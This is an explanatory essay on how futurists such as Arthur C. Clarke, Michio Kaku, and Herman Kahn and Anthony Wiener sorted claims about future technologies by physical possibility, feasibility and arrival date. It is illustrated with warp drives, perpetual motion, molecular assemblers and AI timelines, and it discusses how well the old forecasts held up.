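# How futurist communities classify the plausibility and timing of transformative technology claims

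## Two questions about a future technology: whether it is possible and when it will come

Futurists try to work out how technology will change human life over decades or centuries. Some are scientists who write for the public, some work in policy institutes, some write fiction, and many are amateurs who argue online. Much of their work concerns transformative technology, which would change human life or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Since the early 1960s they have made many schemes for sorting claims about such technology. Most of these schemes sort claims by whether the known laws of physics allow the technology and by when it will arrive.

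People often answer both questions with one word, "plausible". The word can express at least four different judgements, and a claim may do well on one but badly on another.

### Four judgements

People use "cannot" for very different obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives two examples: nothing can travel faster than light, and one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour. A law of nature rules out the first, while the second is impossible only because nobody has built a plane that fast.

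The weakest judgement is that a technology is logically possible. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition, that a statement is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A married bachelor fails this test once "bachelor" is defined as an unmarried man, but nearly everything in science fiction passes.

A technology is physically possible if it is consistent with the known laws of nature. Anything physically possible is therefore also logically possible, but the reverse does not hold. The laws presumably stay the same, but human knowledge of them changes, so a judgement that something is physically possible partly reflects what present evidence fails to rule out. Philosophers also dispute the concept, and some hold that the laws of nature could not have been otherwise. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional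 Inductive Possibility*, argues that the usual notion of physical possibility fits the intuitions of practising physicists less well than an alternative set of notions from the philosopher John Norton. The rough definition is good enough for sorting technologies, provided one remembers that the classifications can change as knowledge does.

Technical feasibility also requires a workable route from present tools to building the technology. Someone who calls a technology technically feasible should be able to name at least most of the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* has a similar distinction between theoretical physical possibility and technological possibility.

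The remaining question is whether anyone will pay for the technology. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger proposed cryonics, the freezing of people at death so that later medicine might revive them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) records in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that few customers came, that a small number of enthusiasts did the work cheaply, and that two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. They ran out of money before anyone had settled whether revival was possible.

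### Four examples

The table gives rough verdicts on four technologies. Some of the entries are open to argument, for reasons that follow.

| | Logically possible? | Physically possible? | Technically feasible? | Will anyone pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it worked |
| Faster-than-light travel | Yes | Probably not | No known route | Not beyond research |
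| Molecular assembler | Yes | Probably, though disputed | No complete route | Little so far |
| Human-level AI | Yes | Yes | Depends on the definition | Yes |

A perpetual motion machine would do work forever without drawing energy from outside. One can describe a world where such machines power every mill without contradiction. In the real world, they would break the laws of thermodynamics, under which energy cannot be created and no engine can turn heat from a single source entirely into work. There would be immediate demand for them because they would have no fuel costs.

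In 1982 the American patent office's Board of Appeals turned down an inventor named Newman, whose motor supposedly gave out more energy than it took in. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the board did not doubt that a skilled worker could build the motor from Newman's description. It denied that the motor would run at more than 100% efficiency, because some of the output could then go back into the input and the machine would run forever. A claim about a technology is therefore a claim about what a device does, and building the device does not settle it. The USPTO's *608 Disclosure*, part of the office's manual for examiners, does not ordinarily require inventors to supply a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion.

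Faster-than-light travel is a harder case than it looks. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a "warp drive", a bubble of distorted spacetime that contracts space in front of a ship and expands it behind. The ship never outruns light in its own neighbourhood, as special relativity requires, yet the bubble carries it to its destination sooner than light would ordinarily get there. Einstein's equations permit the shape. The trouble lies in the matter needed to produce it. Physicists expect ordinary matter to satisfy the weak energy condition,

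$$T_{\mu\nu}t^{\mu}t^{\nu} \ge 0,$$

where T describes the energy and momentum present and t stands for the path through spacetime of any observer moving slower than light. In words, no such observer ever measures a negative density of energy. Alcubierre's bubble breaks the condition, and on a large scale. dos Santos Pereira (2025), in *The Warp Drive*, reviews the estimates: one early calculation asked for negative energy ten orders of magnitude greater than the mass of the visible universe, and a later change to the bubble's geometry brought this down to a few solar masses. The sign stayed negative.

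Several physicists have since tried to design warp drives without negative energy. In 2020 Erik Lentz published a faster-than-light design that supposedly needed none. Celmaster and Rubin (2025), in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*, recomputed it and found regions of negative energy. They traced the discrepancy partly to a sign error, which arose because the function Lentz used did not solve his own equation. Their result agrees with a theorem of Santiago, Schuster and Visser, who showed in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* (2021) that all physically reasonable warp drives within a broad framework break the weak energy condition. However, *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) lists a recent faster-than-light proposal, using infinitely thin membranes, that satisfies the condition and falls outside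 the theorem's assumptions. Dos Santos Pereira also holds that negative density may not be strictly required. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, argue that known physics allows slower-than-light versions in principle, though these would still need ordinary propulsion.

"Probably not" therefore seems a fairer verdict than "no". The weak energy condition is less firmly established than the conservation of energy. Physicists believe that all classical matter meets it, but quantum field theories are known exceptions. Celmaster and Rubin note, however, that nobody has yet described a quantum warp drive. For a large class of warp drives, travel faster than light would also permit travel into the past under certain circumstances, which most physicists expect the laws of nature to prevent. A scheme with a single "impossible" category would group the warp drive with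 the perpetual motion machine without showing that the case against the warp drive is weaker.

The molecular assembler raises questions of engineering more than physics. This proposed machine, associated with the engineer Eric Drexler, would build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, cited preliminary studies that found the idea compatible with all known physical principles. If they were right, he wrote, the only problem left was "bootstrapping", because the first assemblers are hard to make without tools of the same kind. Calling this the "only" problem understates it, since a technology can be consistent with every law of physics and still leave no way to build the first one.

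The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, denied that non-biological assemblers were even physically possible. In the 2005 history, Bostrom replied that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. Bostrom was not neutral, since he was a founder of the movement that took up Drexler's ideas. But he acknowledged that even if assemblers are physically possible, the questions of how difficult they are and how long they will take are "very difficult to settle in advance". He also observed that nanotechnology research was by then receiving billions of dollars, but that little of the work fitted Drexler's vision.

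Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, has an existence proof (an actual example showing that something can exist), which the other three lack. The human brain does that work, and it consists of ordinary matter under ordinary laws. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie expressed a similar idea in the eighteenth century when he described man as "a collection of springs which wind each other up". One may object that the brain shows only that matter can think, not that a digital computer can. Even if a computer can, the brain's existence doesn't tell us how to build one that does. The brain is therefore strong evidence for physical possibility and much weaker evidence for technical feasibility at any particular moment. Companies now pay heavily for AI, and the dispute over feasibility has become in large part a dispute about what "human-level"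 means.

### Dates, ranges and probabilities

Bostrom notes that many early AI researchers underestimated how long the work would take. They could still be right that the technology is possible, because possibility and timing are separate claims. A timing claim states when a technology will exist, and it comes in three forms.

A forecaster can give a single year as a best guess, as in "human-level AI will exist in 2040". Such a point estimate is the easiest kind of forecast to check, but also the most likely to be wrong. It doesn't show how surprised the forecaster would be if it were off by five years or fifty.

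A range covers a period. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that "within thirty years" humanity would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. This range has only an end date, 2023, and it is still awkward to grade because Vinge predicted the means and not the finished machine. People can disagree for years about whether the means existed by then. Forecasters also tend to hedge their ranges with verbs like "could". Bostrom lists several thinkers, including himself, who gave reasons for taking seriously the idea that human-level AI "could" come in the first half of this century. Strictly, that claim would not be refuted if human-level AI failed to arrive by 2050.

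The third form gives a probability by a year: a 10% chance by 2035, say, and a 50% chance by 2060. If T is the unknown year of arrival, the forecaster is stating values of

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

which can only stay level or rise as t grows. It need not ever reach 100%, since the technology may never come. A probability can express a thought that a date cannot, namely that something is unlikely soon and still worth attention. Bostrom makes this argument about superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field), assemblers and uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Even someone who thinks their early arrival quite improbable should take them seriously, he holds, because the effects would be so large. The drawback is that one outcome seldom shows a probability to be wrong. If the event with a 10% chance happens, the forecaster may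 have been unlucky or mistaken, and only a long record of forecasts can help to tell which.

It is now possible to say exactly why "possible" implies no date. For a technology that people have to build on purpose, the chance that it exists by year t is roughly a product:

The probability that a technology will exist by a given date is the product of three probabilities: that it is physically possible, that there will be a workable route to it by that date if it is possible, and that someone will pay for it and finish it by that date if there is a route. Only the second and third depend on the date.

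Suppose, for illustration, that the three numbers for some machine in 2050 are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. Their product is 0.135. If a new calculation removed all doubt about the physics, the first number would rise to 1 and the product to 0.15. The first factor does not depend on the year t, so certainty about the physics cannot supply a date. But anyone who names a year for a technology also asserts, often without argument, that it is possible, feasible and worth funding. Benjamin Franklin separated the two questions in 1773. He wished for a method of embalming people so that a later age could revive them, and guessed that he lived in a century "too near the infancy of science" to see it.

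Engineers use a different kind of scale, which grades what people have already demonstrated. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists nine levels, from a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research at level 1 to documented results from an actual mission at level 9. The levels don't indicate what physics allows or when a technology will reach the next level.

### The people who made the schemes

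Bostrom's history starts the modern discussion with the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, whose essay *Daedalus* (1923) predicted abundant clean energy and children gestated in artificial wombs. The essay became a bestseller and drew replies and successors, including J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), on space colonies and bionic implants. After the Second World War, the discussion continued mainly in science fiction by authors such as Isaac Asimov, Stanislaw Lem and Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke also wrote popular science, and in 1962 he began classifying failures of prediction and the limits of what is possible. The physicist Michio Kaku later did similar work, also for a general audience.

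The 1960s also produced professional futurologists. At the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed innovations by how likely they were to arrive before the year 2000. Their readers included planners and officials who wanted to know what to prepare for. In the same decade F. M. Esfandiary, who later took the name FM-2030, taught future studies at the New School in New York and gathered a circle of optimists. He eventually published a list of signs that someone was a "transhuman", a person on the way to a posthuman era. The signs included plastic surgery, frequent travel and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom complains that nobody ever explained why these traits should bring a person closer to posthumanity than anyone else. The same complaint applies to any classification that assigns labels without stating its criteria.

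Through the 1970s and 1980s, separate groups pursued goals such as life extension, cryonics and space colonies, often without much contact. The Extropians brought many of them together. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its email list became the place where people argued about nanotechnology, uploading and machine intelligence. Bostrom, who knew the community, says the postings varied widely in quality but thinks the best were well ahead of printed books and journals. Participants also liked to predict when technologies would arrive. In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids.

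Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more respectable in universities. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human capacities, and how they classified claims affected which hopes they thought deserved work and money. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on the Extropian list, proposed in 1999 grading ideas by how calmly people could consider them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published long lists of dated predictions in the same years.

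Science-fiction world-builders instead wanted their invented futures to be consistent, so they needed rules for what a story might contain. Orion's Arm, a shared setting that volunteers have built online since 2000, labels its technologies by how well they agree with known science. Critics and fans have also made scales of "hardness" for fiction in general.

The online forecasting community is the youngest of these groups and grew partly out of the Extropians. Robin Hanson, an economist and a regular on the Extropians' mailing list, had argued since about 1990 for betting markets on scientific questions, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. In 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing together on the blog Overcoming Bias, from which the discussion site LessWrong split off in 2009. Many of its readers made a habit of stating the probability that something would happen by a given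 year and scoring their forecasts. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, came out of this culture and gives a month-by-month timeline for transformative technologies.

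## Arthur C. Clarke and Michio Kaku: sorting by the known laws of physics

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science-fiction writer who had studied physics and proposed communications satellites in 1945. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, he began a series of essays about the future in 1958 and published them as a book, *Profiles of the Future: An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible*, in 1962. He wrote that his only concern was "with what, not with when". Because he thought detailed prediction hopeless, he tried to find the boundary within which any future must lie, and he looked for it mainly in physics.

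The physicist Michio Kaku took up much the same project in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008). The first chapter, extracted on Biblio, opens with one of Clarke's laws. Both men asked whether the known laws of physics allow a technology. They also gave dates, but it is much harder to see where those came from.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke started with experts who had wrongly declared something impossible. He blamed two kinds of mistake. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the available facts, but nobody has yet discovered a crucial fact.

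A calculation from 1926 illustrates the failure of nerve. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reprints it among long extracts from the 1999 edition of Clarke's book. Professor A. W. Bickerton wanted to show that no projectile could reach the Moon. To escape the Earth's gravity, an object must travel at about seven miles a second, and at that speed each gram of it carries an energy of

$$\frac{E}{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 \approx 15{,}000 \text{ calories.}$$

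Nitroglycerine, which Bickerton called the most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. That is only a tenth of the energy it would need to escape Earth's gravity, even with nothing to carry, so Bickerton concluded that the proposal was "basically impossible".

The arithmetic is right. Clarke objected, however, that a rocket needs energy and not violence, and that kerosene burning in liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does. More importantly, the fuel does not have to escape. A rocket burns it fairly close to the Earth and leaves the exhaust behind, so a weak fuel only means that the rocket must carry more of it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had published the relevant equation in 1903:

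$$v = u \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and the two masses are those of the rocket with and without its fuel. If the exhaust leaves at three kilometres a second, the rocket must start out about forty times heavier than it finishes. That is a demanding ratio, and engineers cope with it by dropping empty stages on the way up, but it is not an impossible one. Bickerton could have looked the equation up. A Soviet probe hit the Moon 33 years after he wrote.

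Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could work out the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but would never learn their chemical composition. Comte knew of no way to analyse a star without a sample, which nobody could fetch. Physicists later found that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and astronomers could read those patterns in starlight with a spectroscope. Clarke did not blame Comte, since nobody could have imagined the instrument. He was similarly gentle with Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to explain the structure of the atom but made fun of people hoping to draw power from it. Rutherford died in 1937, shortly before the discovery that uranium nuclei can split in a chain reaction.

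Clarke also drew up two lists. One was of discoveries that, as far as he knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance, such as X-rays, lasers and nuclear energy. The other was of things people had expected for centuries, including flying machines, submarines, artificial life, immortality and telepathy. He remarked that some of these had arrived and others might be impossible, but did not claim to know which. The lists imply that a forecast limited to familiar hopes will miss much of what happens.

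Clarke collected cases of people who said "impossible" and were wrong. He did not count the people who said it and were right, such as those who rejected perpetual motion machines, so his examples cannot show how often such confident claims are wrong. He also did not name the mistake of expecting too much. In *Arthur C. Clarke*, an online reprint of the chapter, he wrote that excessive imagination is "much rarer than too little". His examples of it included the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who described flying machines and ships that one man could steer without sails or oars. Bacon was right that people could eventually build such things, but he described them more than six hundred years early.

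### The three laws

Clarke turned these lessons into three laws, adding to them as he revised the book. SF Gateway's *From the Archives* gives their usual wording. The first is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. (In physics, Clarke explained, "elderly" means over thirty.) The second is that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them. The third and most famous is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic," which is the origin of the word "clarketech."

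None of these laws is really a test of whether a technology is possible. The first is a rule about how far to trust an expert, depending on whether the expert calls something possible or impossible. The second recommends a method, which Clarke followed by writing chapters on invisibility and the fourth dimension even though he thought both were almost certainly fantasy. The third implies that sounding like magic is a bad reason to reject a claim, but it doesn't give a reason to accept one, because a fraud may sound like magic too.

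The first law can also mislead people. In 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, reported signs of nuclear fusion at room temperature. Several leading laboratories failed to reproduce the effect, and most scientists dismissed it. Ten years later, in the passage that Arsov reprints, Clarke maintained that the question was still open. He saw a "real possibility" of unlimited clean energy early in the new century, though he granted that it sounded too good to be true. This did not happen. Clarke had been right to distrust experts who called spaceflight impossible, but that distrust gave him no way to recognise when such experts were right.

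He did accept some limits. It seemed to him "as certain as anything can be" that no signal or object will ever travel faster than light.

### A chart of dates

Although Clarke cared about what could be invented and not when, he ended his book with a chart that assigned inventions to dates up to 2100, with separate headings for areas such as transport, communication, manufacturing, biology and physics. tinerj, a member of an online forum for pilots, copied out many of the entries, which put artificial intelligence at 2000, robots at 2020, machine intelligence that exceeds ours at 2080 and a "world brain" at 2100.

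The entry for 2000 shows how hard such forecasts are to judge. The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* reads it as the start of artificial intelligence by the late 1990s and calls it "spot-on". In 2000, Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* compared the technology of the day with HAL, the talking computer in Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and found nothing close to it. Computers could by then beat people at chess, which had once seemed a good test of intelligence. Whether Clarke was right depends on what he meant by "artificial intelligence", which he did not define on the chart. The 2020 entry, "Robots", has the same problem, since car factories were using them long before then. The entry for 2080 is clearer. That date is more than fifty years away, and AI systems already do better than people at a good deal of mental work, so Clarke may have put it too late.

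Clarke's own dates changed. Around 1970, in a talk printed in Caltech's magazine, he said "nobody knows when" ultra-intelligent machines will come, then said a few sentences later that they would probably come by 2001. In 2001 he wrote another list of forecasts, which Kurzweil reproduces in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, and in it he expected AI to reach human level in 2020.

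Clarke's case for the possibility of thinking machines hardly changed throughout. He put it most simply in a 1968 essay, available on organism.earth as *The Mind of the Machine*, where he argued that everyone already knows one thinking machine, their own brain. Even if the brain differs in some basic way from nonliving devices, they may still match what it does, just as aeroplanes fly better than birds despite being made of different materials. This is the same existence proof as before, and it fits arrival dates of 2001, 2020 and 2080 equally well.

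In *Profiles of the Future* Clarke also argued that an electronic brain need not be huge. A neurophysiologist in the 1950s had said that an electronic model of the brain would be as large as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. That estimate assumed vacuum tubes, and transistors soon made it obsolete. Clarke reported that engineers could fit about a hundred thousand components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, a million in the 1960s and hundreds of millions in the 1970s. The brain was still about a thousand times denser, but he expected electronics to pass it and eventually to fit the equivalent of a brain into a matchbox. His argument removes size as an obstacle, but not the problem of connecting the components so that they think. In a 1999 postscript Clarke admitted that a computer like HAL had proved "far more difficult" than any of the enthusiasts had imagined.

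The chart does not follow the physics either. The Engineer reports that Clarke dated gravity control to 2050, thirty years before he expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Yet he conceded in the text that a device for controlling gravity "may not even be possible". He relied instead on a general rule that whenever people need a technology, something turns up to meet the need or get round it.

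### Kaku's three classes

Kaku is a theoretical physicist at the City University of New York and a cofounder of string field theory. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The impossible physics of Harry Potter*, he divided fifteen staples of science fiction into three classes of "impossibility". The name is a little misleading, because he thought most of the fifteen were possible.

| | Definition | Period | Examples |
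|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | Impossible today, but breaks no known law of physics | This century or perhaps the next, in modified form | Teleportation, invisibility, robots |
| Class II | At the very edge of what physicists understand | Millennia to millions of years, if possible at all | Time machines, travel through wormholes |
| Class III | Breaks the known laws of physics | None | Perpetual motion machines, precognition (knowing the future) |

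Lippincott (2008), in *Theories of possibility*, quotes Kaku's time range for Class II as "millennia to millions of years". Reviewers often gave only one end of this range, which spans a factor of about a thousand. The publisher's description on Penguin Random House mentions only millennia, while The Independent's *Physics of the Impossible, By Michio Kaku* mentions only millions of years. Kaku wrote that Class III technologies, if they turned out to be possible, would mean a fundamental shift in our understanding of physics. The astrophysicist Silk (2008), in *Book of the week*, nevertheless gave this class a date, "no sooner than a billion years in the future".

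Kaku put robots in Class I and discussed thinking machines in the same chapter. According to Skeptic magazine, Class I also includes force fields, telepathy, psychokinesis, starships, antimatter, and even extraterrestrials and UFOs, which are not technologies that humans would build. When the book came out, large companies and universities had been working on AI for decades, while nobody had a serious programme to move objects by thought. A reader who knew only that both were in Class I would have expected them at about the same time.

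Kaku's scheme puts faster-than-light travel in Class II and the perpetual motion machine in Class III, a separation that the evidence on warp drives supports. The border is less clear between time machines, which are in Class II, and precognition, which is in Class III. A traveller with a working time machine could bring back news of the future, and the people who heard it would then have something very like precognition. Kaku presumably meant precognition by the mind alone, but it is still odd to put these two ways of learning about the future in different classes.

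Class II also combines two different reasons for delay. Physicists do not know whether the laws of physics allow some of the technologies, and others would require construction on an enormous scale. The Christian Science Monitor mentions particle accelerators ten light-years long and laser beams as large as a star cluster. The long period makes sense for projects of that size, but less sense for an open question in physics, which somebody might answer next year, possibly by showing that the technology is impossible.

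### From "breaks no known law" to "within a century"

Clarke wrote several times that people will achieve in practice whatever is possible in theory, if they want it enough. The future novelist Michael Crichton, then a student, accepted this as "a proven axiom of science" in *The Shape of the Future*, his review of Clarke's book. In Beliefnet's *Michio Kaku interview on Deepak Chopra Wellness Radio-Sirius XM September 19, 2009* (2009), Kaku named artificial intelligence, teleportation and warp drive among things that could become possible "if we advance technology a little bit". When Chopra asked whether they would therefore become technologies at some point, Kaku agreed, giving a shorter version of Clarke's principle: "If it's not forbidden, it's mandatory."

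Silk traces that slogan to the novelist T. H. White. Physicists borrowed it for particles, and it works well there. If no conservation law prevents a particle from decaying in a certain way, some particles will decay that way, because there are enormous numbers of them and each has a chance of doing so at every moment. The slogan holds for technologies only if people keep trying to build them.

Even if people do, the principle only supports "eventually". Suppose, for illustration, that a possible technology has the same small chance h of arriving in any year. The probability that it arrives within t years is then

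$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}.$$

If h is 1% a year, the technology has a 63% chance of arriving within a century. If h is 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. In both cases the probability approaches certainty over a long enough time, which is all the slogan requires. Physics can show that h need not be zero, but predicting arrival within a century also requires an estimate of how large h is, which the laws of physics do not provide.

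Clarke filled in the missing step with an assumption. He wrote in his introduction that, at the present rate of progress, he could not imagine any achievable feat that would take more than a hundred years. He departed from this in a later chapter, where he expected an efficient means of propelling spaceships either within a few decades or in a thousand years.

His examples also suggest that money and demand matter at least as much as physics. In 1945 an atomic bomb weighed about five tons, and anyone could work out that a rocket to carry it between continents would have to weigh about 200 tons, against fourteen for the German V-2. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told the Senate that such a weapon was "impossible for many years". The United States largely gave up long-range rockets for almost five years, until bombs became light enough for smaller rockets. The Soviet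 Union built the 200-ton rocket and used it to reach space first. Clarke called the American decision the greatest failure of nerve in history. But both governments had reached the same figure from the same facts, and they disagreed about whether the rocket was worth building.

The principle also fails in the other direction, because a machine can work and break no law of physics and still not catch on. Clarke had devoted a chapter to vehicles that ride on a cushion of air, and on rereading it after almost forty years he found it "chastening". Such craft carried tourists and soldiers, but the private family version never caught on because it burned too much fuel, made too much noise and blew the ground about. Clarke had imported a four-seater to Sri Lanka, where he lived, but it steered badly, and he gave it to a university after a pile of brushwood tore its skirt. Concorde, the supersonic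 airliner, looked set to have no successor, for reasons he described as commercial and environmental.

Some Class I technologies, such as laser weapons, need advances in engineering rather than physics. The Christian Science Monitor explains that a ray gun is possible if it is plugged in, but nobody has a portable power pack with the output of a commercial power station. A reader can learn from the Class I label that light can carry the energy, but not that the power supply is the problem or whether a solution is ten years away or two hundred.

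Charles Babbage had a similar difficulty in the nineteenth century. He worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, but workshops of the time could not cut gears accurately enough. Clarke recounts that government grants of £17,000 and much of Babbage's own fortune went into his machines. A dozen years after Babbage died, his biographer wrote that the design would "doubtless" always remain a theoretical possibility. Under Kaku's definitions, Babbage's computer would have been in Class I from the start. Computers arrived a little over a century later, as that label would have suggested, but they ran on electronics, which nobody could have foreseen in 1819.

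Kaku's individual chapters have better grounds for their dates than his classes do, because they report what laboratories have already done. Silk's review makes a similar argument for invisibility. New materials can bend light around an object, and the remaining problem is to shape them on scales smaller than a wavelength, so Silk saw no reason why someone should not manage it within a decade or two. A reader can check each step of that argument and see which one would have to fail for the date to slip. But the argument depends mostly on facts about materials and manufacturing.

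### Whether physics is well enough known

A scheme based on the known laws of physics is only as reliable as our knowledge of those laws. Kaku raised this difficulty himself, and Lippincott repeats his cautionary example of the physicist A. A. Michelson, who announced in 1894 that scientists had already discovered the more important laws of physics. Quantum theory followed in 1900 and special relativity in 1905.

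Kaku argues in his preface that earlier scientists called things impossible because they did not know the basic laws of physics, especially those that govern atoms. In his view, physicists now understand these laws over some 43 orders of magnitude in size, from the inside of a proton to the expanding universe, so they can say with reasonable confidence which technologies are improbable and which are truly impossible.

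This sounds uncomfortably like Michelson, but Clarke's own cases give it some support. Bickerton misapplied laws that still hold, and Comte relied on no law at all, so neither was misled by a law that later failed. Clarke also imagined telling a scientist of about 1890 that bringing two pieces of uranium together would release an enormous amount of energy. The scientist would have objected that energy cannot come from nowhere. That principle was correct and still holds, but the scientist would have wrongly assumed that the list of energy sources was complete. New theories also tend to preserve old ones wherever experiments had tested them well. Newton's laws, for example, still work for slow objects despite relativity. Kaku's verdict on perpetual motion therefore seems safe.

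His defence is weaker for the other two classes. Physicists may know the laws without knowing everything they allow, as the uranium example shows. Class II exists because the laws are incomplete where gravity meets quantum theory, a problem Kaku himself works on. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on undiscovered physics. If he is right, machines with that understanding belong in Class II. Otherwise they stay in Class I, and their builders would still have to work out how to make one even with a complete knowledge of physics from the proton to the universe.

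## Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener: three tables of likelihood for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute sorted 135 possible innovations into three tables by how likely each was to arrive before the end of the century. They set this deadline first, whereas Clarke and Kaku started from physics and added dates afterwards.

Kahn had become known for his work as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's original research organisation. In October 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000, which wanted a compilation of likely and possible developments as a starting point for discussing policy. The commission asked Kahn, one of its members, to produce it, and that work led to the book.

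### The three tables

| Authors' description | Items | Stated likelihood by 2000 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One Hundred Technical Innovations Very Likely in the Last Third of the Twentieth Century" | 100 | The authors agreed with "about 90-95 per cent" | Pervasive business use of computers; satellite broadcasts direct to homes; some control of the weather; human hibernation for months or years |
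| "Less likely but important possibilities" | 25 | Even money, "give or take a factor of five" | "True" artificial intelligence; room-temperature superconductors; artificial growth of limbs and organs; suspended animation for years or centuries |
| "Ten radical possibilities" | 10 | Not by 2000, "or perhaps ever" | Interstellar travel; antigravity; life expectancy well beyond 150 years |

Kahn and Wiener limited their first table to innovations that they thought would each make a significant change by itself. They explained this in their article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a journal issue that printed the same hundred items. The change might be spectacular, like crossing an ocean by rocket in half an hour, or merely widespread, like paper clothes. They expected most people to regard the first 25 items as progress and many to want governments to restrain the next 25, which included new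 propaganda techniques and surveillance. They added the last fifty partly to show how easily one could produce a list of a hundred "almost certain" innovations.

The test for likelihood was looser. An item qualified for the first table if, in the book's words, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000. For almost any technology, the most optimistic responsible person is much more optimistic than the average one, so this rule tends to let in too much. As a second check, Kahn and Wiener agreed with most of the list themselves, but they did not explain how they reached that judgment.

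The second table lists items that are substantially less likely to succeed but would be important if they did. The third combines two judgements, because "not by 2000" concerns timing and "perhaps ever" may concern possibility. The table does not show that interstellar travel at ordinary speeds breaks no known law of physics, whereas antigravity may well break one.

"True" artificial intelligence stands in the second table. Even money "give or take a factor of five" means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, and odds of a to b correspond to a probability of

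$$p = \frac{a}{a+b},$$

so the range runs from about 17% to 83%. Kahn and Wiener therefore gave "true" AI at least one chance in six of existing by 2000, and possibly five in six. They put the word "true" in quotation marks without defining it. The first table also contains a good deal of what people now call AI. Item 76 expected computers to help with translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design and to serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". Computers in 2000 did some of this, but the collaborator came later.

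### What "very likely" meant

Kahn and Wiener used several labels for likelihood. In the article, they called the hundred innovations "likely" in a heading, but a page earlier they wrote that innovation in these areas would "almost certainly" occur. In the book, they used "very likely" and "probable". They also denied that the book was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although Time's review, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, introduced them as "two professional prophets".

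In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tried to work out what Kahn and Wiener meant. Most of their book consists of "surprise-free projections", scenarios that continue current trends. They warned that such a scenario could be the most likely of a thousand and still have a probability well below one in a hundred. Muehlhauser thinks their denial applies to these scenarios but not to the tables, which come with something close to betting odds.

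Kahn and Wiener's claim to agree with 90–95% of the estimates can be read in two ways. They may have expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or they may have agreed that 90–95 of them had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which could mean a chance of, say, 65–90% each. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the second table's odds go up to 83%. If every item in that table was less likely than every item in the first, the first table's items must all have had odds above 83%.

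This argument depends on reading a casual phrase about betting as an exact boundary, and Kahn and Wiener may not have minded some overlap. But an article they published the same year uses the phrase "almost certainly", which also supports the first reading. Even the second reading implies roughly 60 to 83 successes.

### Eight judges

In 2002 the forecasting researcher Richard Albright published an evaluation of the hundred items. Albright asked eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds across a range of sciences to grade each item independently on a five-point scale:

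1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has come true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true
3. "Not Yet": it might happen but hasn't
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

An item counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed.

The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasting and the many applications of lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and power generation, cheap ground-based missile defence, and human hibernation for hours or days. Nuclear explosives could move earth, and American engineers had dug an enormous crater with one in 1962, but the fallout made it hard to win support for the method.

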